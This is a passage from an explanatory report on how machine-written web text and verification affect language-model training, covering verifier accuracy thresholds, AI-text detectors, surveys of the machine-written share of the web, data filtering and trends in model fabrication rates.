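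A single copy of a false claim probably produces almost no new copies through training alone. Topaz and colleagues found that models without web search almost never reproduced fabricated references that had already appeared in print. But models with web search could find the claim and repeat it until it appears on enough pages for later models to learn it in training. Those models could then state the claim without searching, even if the pages were removed.

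None of the three cases shows this whole sequence. "Vegetative electron microscopy" comes closest, with 22 papers after two early ones, but it began with human errors, and the count alone is not enough to calculate R. That would require tracing the source of the phrase in each later paper.

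## Can checking stop the compounding?

Checking can stop errors from compounding if the verifier has information that the model lacks. A model generates many candidate answers, a verifier accepts some of them, and developers train the next model on those. The next model can then be better than the previous one. But it also learns the errors that the verifier accepted, and repeated rounds can make those errors more common.

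### How good must the verifier be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested the method on a mathematical task where they could calculate every correct answer. They trained a small neural network on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of a matrix, the numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20% of new matrices. When it listed 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it ranked highest was that accurate for only 19%, so it often ranked an inaccurate answer above an accurate one.

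The researchers then had the network solve up to 10 million new matrices and trained new networks on its answers. A network trained on unchecked answers was worse than the original, even with 50 times as much data. When they kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

A real verifier makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a share p of the candidates is wrong, and the verifier accepts a share φ of the right ones and a share ψ of the wrong ones, so that ψ is its false-acceptance rate. The accepted answers then consist of (1 − p)φ right ones and pψ wrong ones. If each question has only two possible answers, a model with plenty of data learns the majority answer, so training works if:

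(1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a simple classifier has 100% accuracy below this threshold and 0% above it. Without checking, φ and ψ are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 90%, so training can succeed even if the model gets 80% of answers wrong.

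On the eigenvalue task, new networks beat the original even when the verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers. With about 80% of the answers wrong, the formula's limit for the false-acceptance rate is 25%. The networks probably improved despite exceeding it because more than half of the wrong answers were within 2% of the truth, but fabricated references are rarely near misses.

The formula also treats the verifier as equally likely to catch every error. A verifier that catches 90% of errors overall may miss one popular misconception every time. For that misconception, ψ is 1 and the threshold returns to about 50%.

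Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters in the formula, so a strict verifier that throws away many good answers can still work well. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) confirms this for models that learn from their own computer programs. In training sets of equal size, making a quarter of the accepted programs wrong lowered the success rate on new problems by 1.58 percentage points. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs lowered it by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In reinforcement learning, where a rejection penalises the model instead of just removing an example, rejecting correct programs did more harm than accepting wrong ones.

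A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of them. Using Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, to choose which ones to keep worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama 2 itself worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. Developers should therefore measure φ and ψ on a sample with known answers before they rely on a verifier.

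The best selection method compared each machine-written summary with the professional summary of the same article and kept those with the most words in common. Training on the best eighth of the machine-written summaries gave better results than training on all the professional ones. But this method needed a human summary of every article, so people had already done the work that the synthetic text was supposed to save. Word overlap is also a weak test of truth, since a summary with one wrong date has nearly the same words as a correct one.

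### Why the model ends up where the verifier is

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers repeat the process many times. Suppose people's average height is 170 cm, a model estimates 167 cm, and the verifier rejects heights that are too far from 171 cm. The accepted heights average closer to 171 than the model's estimate, so the next model's estimate moves toward 171. If each round halves the distance to 171, the estimates are 169, 170, 170.5 and 170.75. The model is exactly right after two rounds, then gets worse as it approaches the verifier's error of 1 cm too high.

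Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. After k rounds:

expected squared distance from the verifier's position ≤ ρ^(2k) × initial squared distance + sampling error

Here ρ is a number below 1 (½ in the example), so the first term shrinks towards zero. The sampling error also disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but does not change where it ends. Without a verifier, nothing moves the model in a particular direction, so accumulating old data can limit the error but not reduce it.

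The researchers also tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of images that looked most real. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, its images became much worse.

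The verifier had learned from those 60,000 real images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. When the verifier had seen fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a similar test with a small language model and news summaries, training with checking improved the model at first, but the gains then levelled off. Training without checking brought no lasting improvement. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes one true set of parameters, which may not exist for natural language.

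Checking against a narrow set of data can even cause model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and check synthetic examples only against their own. The examples they accept resemble that data and lack the variety found in the wider world. The problem was smaller when the organisations shared a common reference.

A proof checker has no comparable bias, because it applies the same rules to every proof. Still, perfect verification does not make progress accelerate. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) followed a model that trained for two rounds on its own verified solutions. On the easier problems, the share it could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points and then by 2.3. On the harder problems, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points, too similar to show that one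 round's progress had sped up the next.

### Why checking must get stricter over time

A verifier with a blind spot gets less useful as the model improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains that training removes the errors the verifier can detect and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors and the verifier catches 900. If training eliminates those 900, the verifier accepts all 100 that remain. Its false-acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 100% although the verifier hasn't changed, and the model now appears to make no errors.

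The problem is worst when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that answered questions about medical images and then revised their answers over five turns, using their own verdicts as feedback. In 88% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the model accepted a wrong answer at some point. A better checking procedure cut this to 43%.

Even a verifier without blind spots can let in more errors than discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a model that searches for new true results, such as theorems or useful molecules. Each candidate is a new true result with probability M, false with probability U, or otherwise a true result that the model has already found. If the verifier accepts a share r of the true candidates and a share δ of the false ones, N candidates yield about NrM new true results and NδU false ones. The false share of the newly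 accepted results is therefore:

false share = δU/(rM + δU)

The formula assumes that few discoveries appear twice in the same batch. Suppose that half of all candidates are false, and the verifier accepts 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. As discoveries become rarer, the false share rises steeply:

| Chance that a candidate is a new true result (M) | False share of newly accepted results | False-acceptance rate needed to keep the false share at 5% |
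|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.95% |
| 0.01 | 36% | 0.095% |
| 0.001 | 85% | 0.0095% |

M falls because an AI model finds the easy results first. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, the number of candidates needed for D discoveries grows as D^α, with α above 1. If α is 2, twice as many discoveries require four times as many candidates.

A routine audit that samples from all accepted results could easily miss this decline, because most of those results are true and not new to the model. In this example, about 1.1% of everything the verifier accepts is false, whether M is 0.1 or 0.001. To notice that 85% of the new results are false, an auditor has to sample them separately.

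The false share does not have to rise. It stays the same if the model also produces fewer false candidates, so that U falls as fast as M. And if δ is practically zero, as it is for a formal proof whose statement someone has confirmed, rare discoveries are no more likely to be false than common ones.

Otherwise, each discovery takes more work to check, for two reasons. When M falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the verifier has to examine 100 times as many candidates to find each new true result, and its false-acceptance rate also has to be 100 times lower. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest that this rate might be inversely proportional to the work spent on each check raised to some power a, though they don't estimate a for any real verifier. If a is 1, each check takes 100 times as much work, and the total per discovery rises 10,000-fold. If a is 2, each check takes 10 times as much work, and the total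 rises 1,000-fold.

Retraining can then reinforce the errors that the verifier misses. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, each round makes accepted results more likely to appear again. Suppose each round doubles their probability relative to true results that the AI has not found yet. After ten rounds, the probability of a false result that the verifier accepted early has grown 1,024-fold relative to that of an undiscovered true one, and the AI may never find the true one.

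A fixed anchor prevents this runaway effect. If each new model must stay as close to a fixed source, such as the original pretrained model, as it does to its predecessor, the same false result never grows by more than a factor of two. The anchor limits how far the error spreads but does not remove it from the training data. Avestimehr and colleagues model probabilities directly and do not simulate neural network training, so their numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

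### A filter for plausibility is not a check for truth

Developers often filter text by how probable it looks to a model, because this is much cheaper than checking claims. Le tested several such filters on the simple word model of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In each round, the model wrote twice as much text as the next one needed, and a filter chose which half to keep. No fresh data were added. After 12 model generations, the results were:

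| Text that the filter kept | Rare words left | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 7.7 times |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 times |
| The half most likely according to the model itself | 24% | 7.9 times |
| The half most likely according to a reference model | 2% | 11.2 times |
| The half most similar to phrases in human text | 3% | 107.5 times |
| The half with the most rare words | 56% | 12.3 times |

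The reference model was trained on a separate part of the same book, so it was a reasonable test of Darwin's style. Filtering with it still did far more damage than not filtering. A sentence with a rare word is usually less probable than one without, so the filter removes rare words faster than chance would. Favouring rare words doesn't solve the problem either, because it also keeps garbled sentences that contain them.

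Filtering a model's output by the probability the model assigned to it had little effect on the word model but a large effect on OPT-125m. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, only 5% of the rare words were left after ten model generations, compared with 57% for a random half.

Such a filter also lets through plausible fabrications such as "Dekker and Rowe (2017)" and may reject true claims because they are surprising. Le therefore distinguishes filters that compare text with other text from filters that test it against the world. Le did not test the second kind and relies on experiments by Feng and colleagues and others for evidence that it works.

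### What detectors of machine-written text can do

A program that recognises machine-written text can also be used to filter training data. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that developers could run on a collection of text before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for each document. The scores tend to differ more for human writing. The program combines the three measurements into one score for how far the collection differs from human text written before chatbots became common.

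In small tests on text from four language models, the program gave a machine-written document a higher score than a human one 82% to 96% of the time, even when it used no scoring model related to the one that wrote the document. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the largest of the four models was about the size of OPT-125m. Text from current chatbots is probably harder to recognise. The researchers also had not tested the program on text from models trained on earlier models' output, although that was their reason for building it.

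Repetitive human writing can look machine-made. The program flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples when it used a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of human text. Calibrating the threshold on a separate set of documents lowered this to about 4%. However, most of the samples came from templates, not real documents. Myakala and colleagues did not test text by non-native speakers, which may also have a limited vocabulary.

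They then tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. They mixed documents stating eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% machine-written, then removed the documents scored as most suspicious before training. Filtering didn't help, because the model learned seven or all eight of the facts without it. When they removed 75% of the collection, the filter began to delete documents that stated the facts, and the model recalled only five or six.

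Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would do little to lower the share of claims that are false. If 6% of the claims in the machine-written half of a collection are false, compared with 4% in the human-written half, deleting the machine-written half lowers the overall share only from 5% to 4%. A detector is more useful for preserving variety. Le mentions a 2025 experiment by Drayson and colleagues in which selecting training text with a detector prevented model collapse, probably because this removed the phrases that models overuse.

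### Who pays for finding things out?

All the successful verifiers depended on knowledge that someone had to produce, such as professional summaries or real images. On the web, much of that knowledge comes from people who look something up or investigate it, then write about it. Fewer people may do this if they can ask a chatbot instead. Le models this choice using Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution. In this paradox, copying others takes little effort, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody copied.

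In Le's model, a right answer is worth 1. People can find it out for themselves at a cost c, which leaves them with 1 − c, or ask a model that is right with probability a, at almost no cost. They choose whichever pays more, and what they write becomes training text for the next model. If a is higher than 1 − c, more people ask the model. They then write less from their own knowledge, and the next model is less accurate. If a is lower than 1 − c, people go back to finding things out, and the next model improves. The balance is at:

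model accuracy = 1 − c

If finding an answer without the model costs 30% of the answer's value, the model's accuracy settles at 70%, however well it is designed. People are then no better off than they were before the model existed.

Some people must keep finding things out to sustain even this accuracy. If copying is perfect and a share u of the facts changes between model generations, the share of training text that must come from them is:

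fresh share = u(1 − c)/(c(1 − u))

With c = 0.3 and 5% of facts changing, this is about 12%. If copying preserves only 90% of what each model knows, Le's fuller formula gives 29%. When models publish text directly, more people have to find things out for themselves, because the models' text dilutes their writing. If that text makes up 60% of the training text, 31% of people have to do so to supply the same 12%.

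Checking can restore the model's accuracy. Suppose people can also ask the model, check its answer at a cost v, and find out for themselves only if the answer is wrong. Le proves that this pays if v is less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 when c = 0.3. In that case some people check and the rest simply ask, and the balance moves to:

model accuracy = 1 − v/(1 − c)

When the cost of a check, v, is 0.05, the model reaches about 93% accuracy instead of 70%, and people are better off by the same amount. When v is 0.1, it reaches 86%. When v is 0.21 or more, nobody gains by checking and accuracy returns to 70%. The balance is stable because people check less when the model gets better and more when it gets worse.

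The training text must also contain enough of what the checkers write. If models write 60% of it directly and 5% of the facts change, accuracy can't rise above about 88% even if everyone checks. Making checks easier for users would not help then. Publishers would have to check the models' text too, or developers would have to leave it out of the training data.

The bleak result without checking depends partly on the assumption that finding things out costs everyone the same. When Le spread the cost evenly across people, from 0 to 0.6, with models writing 30% of the text directly, accuracy settled at 81%. The average benefit was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model, and most of the gain went to people with high costs. People with low costs kept finding things out and were no worse off than before.

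Le's results come from equations and simulations, not from real users. Le assumes that the next training set reflects whatever people write, but developers also buy data, hire experts and train on verified answers. Le also assumes that people who check always catch a wrong answer, and that people base their choices on the AI model's actual accuracy. Lijo's calculations suggest that the last assumption matters, because people who overestimate a model's reliability check too little. In Le's model, accuracy would then settle below 93% even though checking took little effort.

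## How much of the web is machine-written, and have models in use suffered?

Estimates of machine-written text for 2026 range from a tenth of all English web pages to half of new English articles, largely because researchers have counted different things. There is no clear sign so far that this text has made the leading models worse, but the available tests would probably miss a moderate loss of rare knowledge.

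### Five surveys of the web

Four of the five main surveys sample Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages that many developers train models on. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole English websites from 15 pages each. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and lists with a publication date.

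*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive instead. The target sample for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 was 10,000 newly archived addresses, with at most one per site.

| Survey | What it counted | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
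| He and Govindan | English websites that are mostly machine-written | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |

Most of these figures include text that a person wrote and a model then edited. He and Govindan tried to exclude such text, so their figure is lower than it would be if they had counted it.

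### Old pages and new pages

Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 10% of all pages but 35% of recent ones, because many pages on the web predate ChatGPT. It flagged about 1% of those older pages. At those rates, an overall share of 10% means that about a quarter of all pages were published after ChatGPT's release. This estimate is rough because Pew Research Center could date only 10% to 15% of pages, and those may not be typical.

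The same distinction helps to reconcile two trends that seem to conflict. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. If half of new articles are machine-written every year, the machine-written share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate.

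A steady share of new articles in Graphite's sample doesn't by itself explain why the rise has sped up, but that sample leaves out most of the web. Visokay and colleagues found that nearly four fifths of the increase they measured came from the sites with the fewest important links to them. These sites mostly belong to individuals, local organisations and small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a hair salon in Germany, and many of their pages are not articles.

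Official and well-connected sites contain less machine-written text. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 10% of .com pages in 2026, 4.6% of .org pages, and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues' estimates are higher but follow the same order, with 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for .edu and .gov. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

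People therefore come across less machine-written text than its share of the web suggests. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, and about two thirds had at least one mostly machine-written site among the top 20 results. If such sites were spread evenly across searches, they would make up about one result in 20. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could classify fewer than a third of the sites that appeared.

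### How detector errors change the numbers

No survey can observe directly who wrote a page. Each one relies on a detector of machine-written text, which makes two kinds of mistake:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of machine-written pages, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake.

False alarms matter most when machine-written text is rare. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites are machine-written and the detector catches them all, but also flags 1% of the human-written ones. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags 500 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about one flagged site in six is a mistake. Missed sites matter more once machine-written text is common. If the true share is 30% and the detector catches 72% of it, the flagged share is about 22%, even when the same 1% false-alarm rate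 is included.

Detectors can do much worse on real web pages than on test documents. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written, it flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, possibly because it was reacting to website templates. The researchers corrected their counts by subtracting these false alarms and adding an estimate of the pages the detector missed.

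The correction is least reliable for languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages with no English are machine-written, compared with 33% of pages entirely in English. But the detector, Open Pangram, caught only 36% of the non-English machine-written text in their tests, which used models from around 2023 and did not cover French, Spanish or Japanese. If it catches more than 36% of such text on the web, the true share is below 17%.

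Evidence that doesn't depend on detectors also suggests a steep rise in machine-written text outside English. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that researchers inspected by hand the most common sites in collections of South Slavic web text. They removed 1% of the text collected in 2021 and 2022 as low-quality or automatically generated, but about 15 times as much from the 2024 collection. Not all of the removed text came from language models.

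### Why two surveys with the same detector disagree

Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the machine-written share of English pages is about three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier, although both used Open Pangram. Machine-written pages that the detector missed explain only a little of the gap. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72% of machine-written ones, the corrected figure is about 13%.

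The choice of pages probably explains more. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, keeping 58% of the pages in the archive. If the dropped pages contained no machine-written text, the 33% would become about 19% of all English pages. They also removed menus and other standard text before running the detector. Bestvater and colleagues used the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that this text contains too much of such material, which may make a few machine-written paragraphs harder to detect.

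The two teams also chose different thresholds. Open Pangram gives each text a score, and Bestvater and colleagues set their threshold to match the results of a stricter commercial detector from the same company. This reduced false alarms but probably made the detector miss more of the lightly edited text.

The true share of all English pages probably lies between the two figures. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is more useful for questions about training, because developers also discard pages with hardly any text.

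The surveys are not fully independent, because all but He and Govindan's used a detector from the company Pangram. Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two competitors, and Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, but a blind spot in Pangram's method could still bias several surveys in the same direction.

Individual verdicts are also much less reliable than the totals. According to Pew Research Center, Open Pangram and the company's commercial detector agreed on 96% of pages, but most of those were pages both classified as human. If the two flagged about the same number of pages, the published agreement statistics imply that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. A developer who used such a detector to clean training data would remove many pages that another detector would keep.

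### The forecast of 90% by 2026

Many articles about the future of the web quote a forecast that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. They usually attribute it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, which repeated it in a 2022 report on deepfakes as an estimate by experts. The forecast also covered images and video, so the surveys of text don't test it exactly, but it was far too high for text. About half of new articles, the category with the highest measured share, are machine-written, and the estimate for all pages is about a quarter.

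A higher share would not necessarily mean more false claims, because a machine-written page can be accurate.

### Has the web become less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues found no increase in false claims as AI text spread, but their test was too small to rule out a substantial one. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims from each website in a sample. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. The researchers compared each month's share of refuted claims with its share of AI text and found a slight negative correlation of −0.19, which chance could easily explain.

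Each person checked claims from five websites, so the study produced at most 1,250 verdicts, or about 38 for each of the 33 months. If 5% of claims are false, chance alone typically moves a rate based on 38 claims by about 3.5 percentage points. If AI text contained twice as many false claims as human text, then with 35% of new sites using AI, the overall error rate would have risen only from 5% to 6.75%, an increase the test would very likely have missed.

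The checking was also quick. People spent an average of 41 minutes on up to 25 claims, or less than two minutes per claim if they had all 25. Some false claims take longer than that to refute, and the study counted only claims that someone had refuted. In The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal says that AI could still be increasing the number of claims that nobody can check. This would fit the audit of model-written encyclopedia articles described earlier, in which checkers could confirm a much smaller share of claims about obscure subjects.

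A more sensitive test would compare machine-written and human-written pages from the same month, because many other things about the web also change over time. Dolezal and colleagues made that comparison for variety. Machine-written sites were more alike in meaning than human-written ones, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Both figures are low because most websites have little in common. Months with more AI text also had more similar websites overall, and this correlation was too strong to dismiss as chance.

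This loss of variety may matter for future models even if the claims are accurate. In the replacement experiments, rare content disappeared before common content. If many sites explain the same popular points in similar ways, a model has fewer chances to learn anything unusual.

### How much machine-written text reaches a training set?

A training set normally contains less machine-written text than the newest crawl, because developers combine crawls from many years. If a developer drew equally on every month from January 2019 to August 2026, only about 6% of the pages would be machine-written, based on Visokay and colleagues' growth rates. This assumes that filters remove human-written and machine-written pages at the same rate. A developer who used only pages collected since January 2025 would start with about 17%.

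Developers also stop collecting text some months before they release a model. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff date for Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that even in early 2024 only 7% of .com pages were machine-written. Models from that period therefore provide little evidence about the effects of training on today's web.

The leading companies disclose few details about their training data. Penedo and colleagues call data selection a closely guarded trade secret, and some companies publish a model's parameters but not its training data. OpenAI says that it filters its training data, but not how much machine-written text remains. It has also licensed articles from publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp. Licensed news comes from known authors, but it can't replace the obscure facts that appear only on small websites.

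The best public description of filtering is for FineWeb, an English data set that Penedo and colleagues built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed adult sites, text in other languages, and repetitive or broken pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules about punctuation, line length and repeated lines reduced it to 15 trillion. None of these steps tests whether a claim is true, and they let some gibberish through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of computer-generated nonsense in FineWeb.

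Removing duplicates only partly limits the spread of a false claim. FineWeb's method looks for documents that share at least about 75% of their five-word sequences, so it catches copied pages but not differently worded articles that repeat the same false claim. It also removes duplicates within each crawl separately, so a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times, along with any false claim on it. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, but for one old crawl this deleted 90% of the text, and what remained was worse than what was deleted.

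Stricter filters may favour machine-written text. To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection drawn from FineWeb, researchers had Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to discard 92% of FineWeb. The researchers told Llama 3 to give higher scores to clear, coherent and well-organised writing, which chatbots produce easily, and a page could score well without anyone checking its facts.

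Filters that discard 90% of the data also leave too little for training runs as large as that of Llama 3.1, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a project by the chip company NVIDIA. The team therefore relied less on fixed rules, combined several quality classifiers, and used language models to rephrase existing pages. So developers add some synthetic text to training sets on purpose, in addition to what enters by accident.

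### Synthetic text that developers add on purpose

The largest controlled study of training on deliberately generated text found that it can help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with rephrased and textbook-style synthetic text. A model produced the rephrased text by rewriting existing web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers, and the textbook-style text by writing new lessons on subjects taken from web pages.

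With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. Text rephrased by a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was no more useful than text rephrased by one with 8 billion.

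Synthetic textbook-style text did worse, and models trained only on it made noticeably larger prediction errors. Kang and colleagues compare this result with model collapse. But a mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, so "collapse" is a strong word for the effect of using this text in moderation.

The difference is plausible because the two kinds of text get their facts from different places. When a model rephrases a page, it takes most of the facts from that page, so the result can preserve knowledge the model lacks. When it writes a textbook chapter from a short outline, it has to supply the facts from what it learned in training. A web page that a chatbot wrote from a short prompt is probably more like the textbook chapter than the rephrased page.

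The comparison may make synthetic text look better than it is, because the web text was unfiltered and some of the benefit of rephrasing could come from cleaning up badly written pages. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they knew particular facts. They also trained only one round of models, so the study can't show whether errors would build up over several rounds.

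*It's All Training* (2026) tests factual recall more directly. The models in the study trained only on almost 80 billion synthetic tokens built from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and they recalled facts from those articles better than comparable open models did. So a training set can be entirely synthetic and still pass on human knowledge, if each piece starts from a good source. The result gives little evidence about facts outside the chosen articles, and those articles cover only a tiny part of the knowledge a general chatbot needs.

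Machine-written text is also entering Wikipedia, although less than the rest of the web. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of older articles. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles, which suggests that at least 4% of these were machine-written in 2024, before Wikipedia's editors introduced the stricter rules described earlier.

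### Do newer crawls produce worse models?

The most direct way to test the effect of accidental synthetic text is to train the same model on crawls from different years. Hugging Face's 2024 article on the FineWeb data set reports such an experiment. For each of the 96 crawls, the researchers trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens from that crawl alone, then tested all 192 models on the same benchmarks.

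Models trained on the last few crawls were among the better ones, even though words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more common since 2023. The researchers could not explain why some crawls were better than others. They concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm, at least in small training runs, and might have helped.

This is reassuring about the web of early 2024 but is much weaker evidence about the present web, because the machine-written share of .com pages has since risen about fourfold. The benchmarks mostly test common sense, school science and general knowledge, so they would barely detect a loss of obscure facts. Each model was also trained on a single crawl, so none shows what happens when developers keep adding new crawls to old ones.

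A large developer could repeat the experiment on crawls from 2025 and 2026 at little cost. The 192 models took about 60,000 hours on a single high-end chip, or just over 300 hours each. Adding questions about rare facts that have not changed since before ChatGPT's release would make the results much more informative.

### Are newer models fabricating more?

The published figures don't show a steady rise in fabrication, which we might expect if machine-written web text were seriously damaging new models. In April 2025 OpenAI did report an increase on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures. The newer model, o3, gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%, because it attempted many more.

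Later that year, however, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini in the comparison described in the first section, mainly because it declined to answer about half the time.

In both comparisons, the error rate depended heavily on how often the model was willing to guess:

| Test | Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | o1 | 63% | 47% | 16% |
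| Public figures | o3 | 92% | 59% | 33% |
| Short factual questions | o4-mini | 99% | 24% | 75% |
| Short factual questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 48% | 22% | 26% |

A fabrication rate can therefore rise while a model's knowledge improves, or fall while its knowledge stays the same. The share of correct answers is more relevant for detecting damage from the web. The small drop from 24% to 22% is not good evidence of damage, because a model that guesses less often also gets fewer answers right by luck.

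In 2026 results on Artificial Analysis's test, Claude Fable 5.1 had record accuracy but answered about 24% of all questions wrong, whereas Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed on the revised version. Both companies can collect text from the same public web, so a gap this large more likely comes from how they trained their models to handle uncertainty.

The results of the biomedical reference test are less favourable, since models from 2026 still invented more than a third of the references. But rates varied so widely between models that an average for one year is little evidence of whether models are getting better or worse. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, mentioned in the first section, suggests improvement.

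### Why improving models can still hide damage

Models have improved enough in other ways to solve open mathematical problems, so synthetic text on the web has not stopped progress. But this is weak evidence about factual knowledge, because mathematical ability depends heavily on later training with answers that a program can check. That training doesn't rely on the quality of ordinary web pages.

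Better methods can also hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose machine-written web text lowers a new model's accuracy on obscure questions by three percentage points, while a larger model and better training raise it by ten. The developer reports a gain of seven points, and nobody outside the company can see that it could have been ten. To measure the loss, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-written pages and one with human text of similar quality in their place. For a leading model, a second full training run would be extremely expensive.

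Web search also makes the damage harder to see. A chatbot that looks up a village's history can give the right answer even if the underlying model can no longer do so without searching. This helps the user, but tests of the complete chatbot then reveal little about what the model learned in training.

The record accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test is some evidence against a large general loss of factual knowledge, but it doesn't rule out smaller losses in areas the questions don't cover. Models first lose facts that appear on only a few web pages, and few benchmarks include such facts. A better test would ask successive models of similar size thousands of questions about them, without web search, and include only facts that people had documented before 2022.
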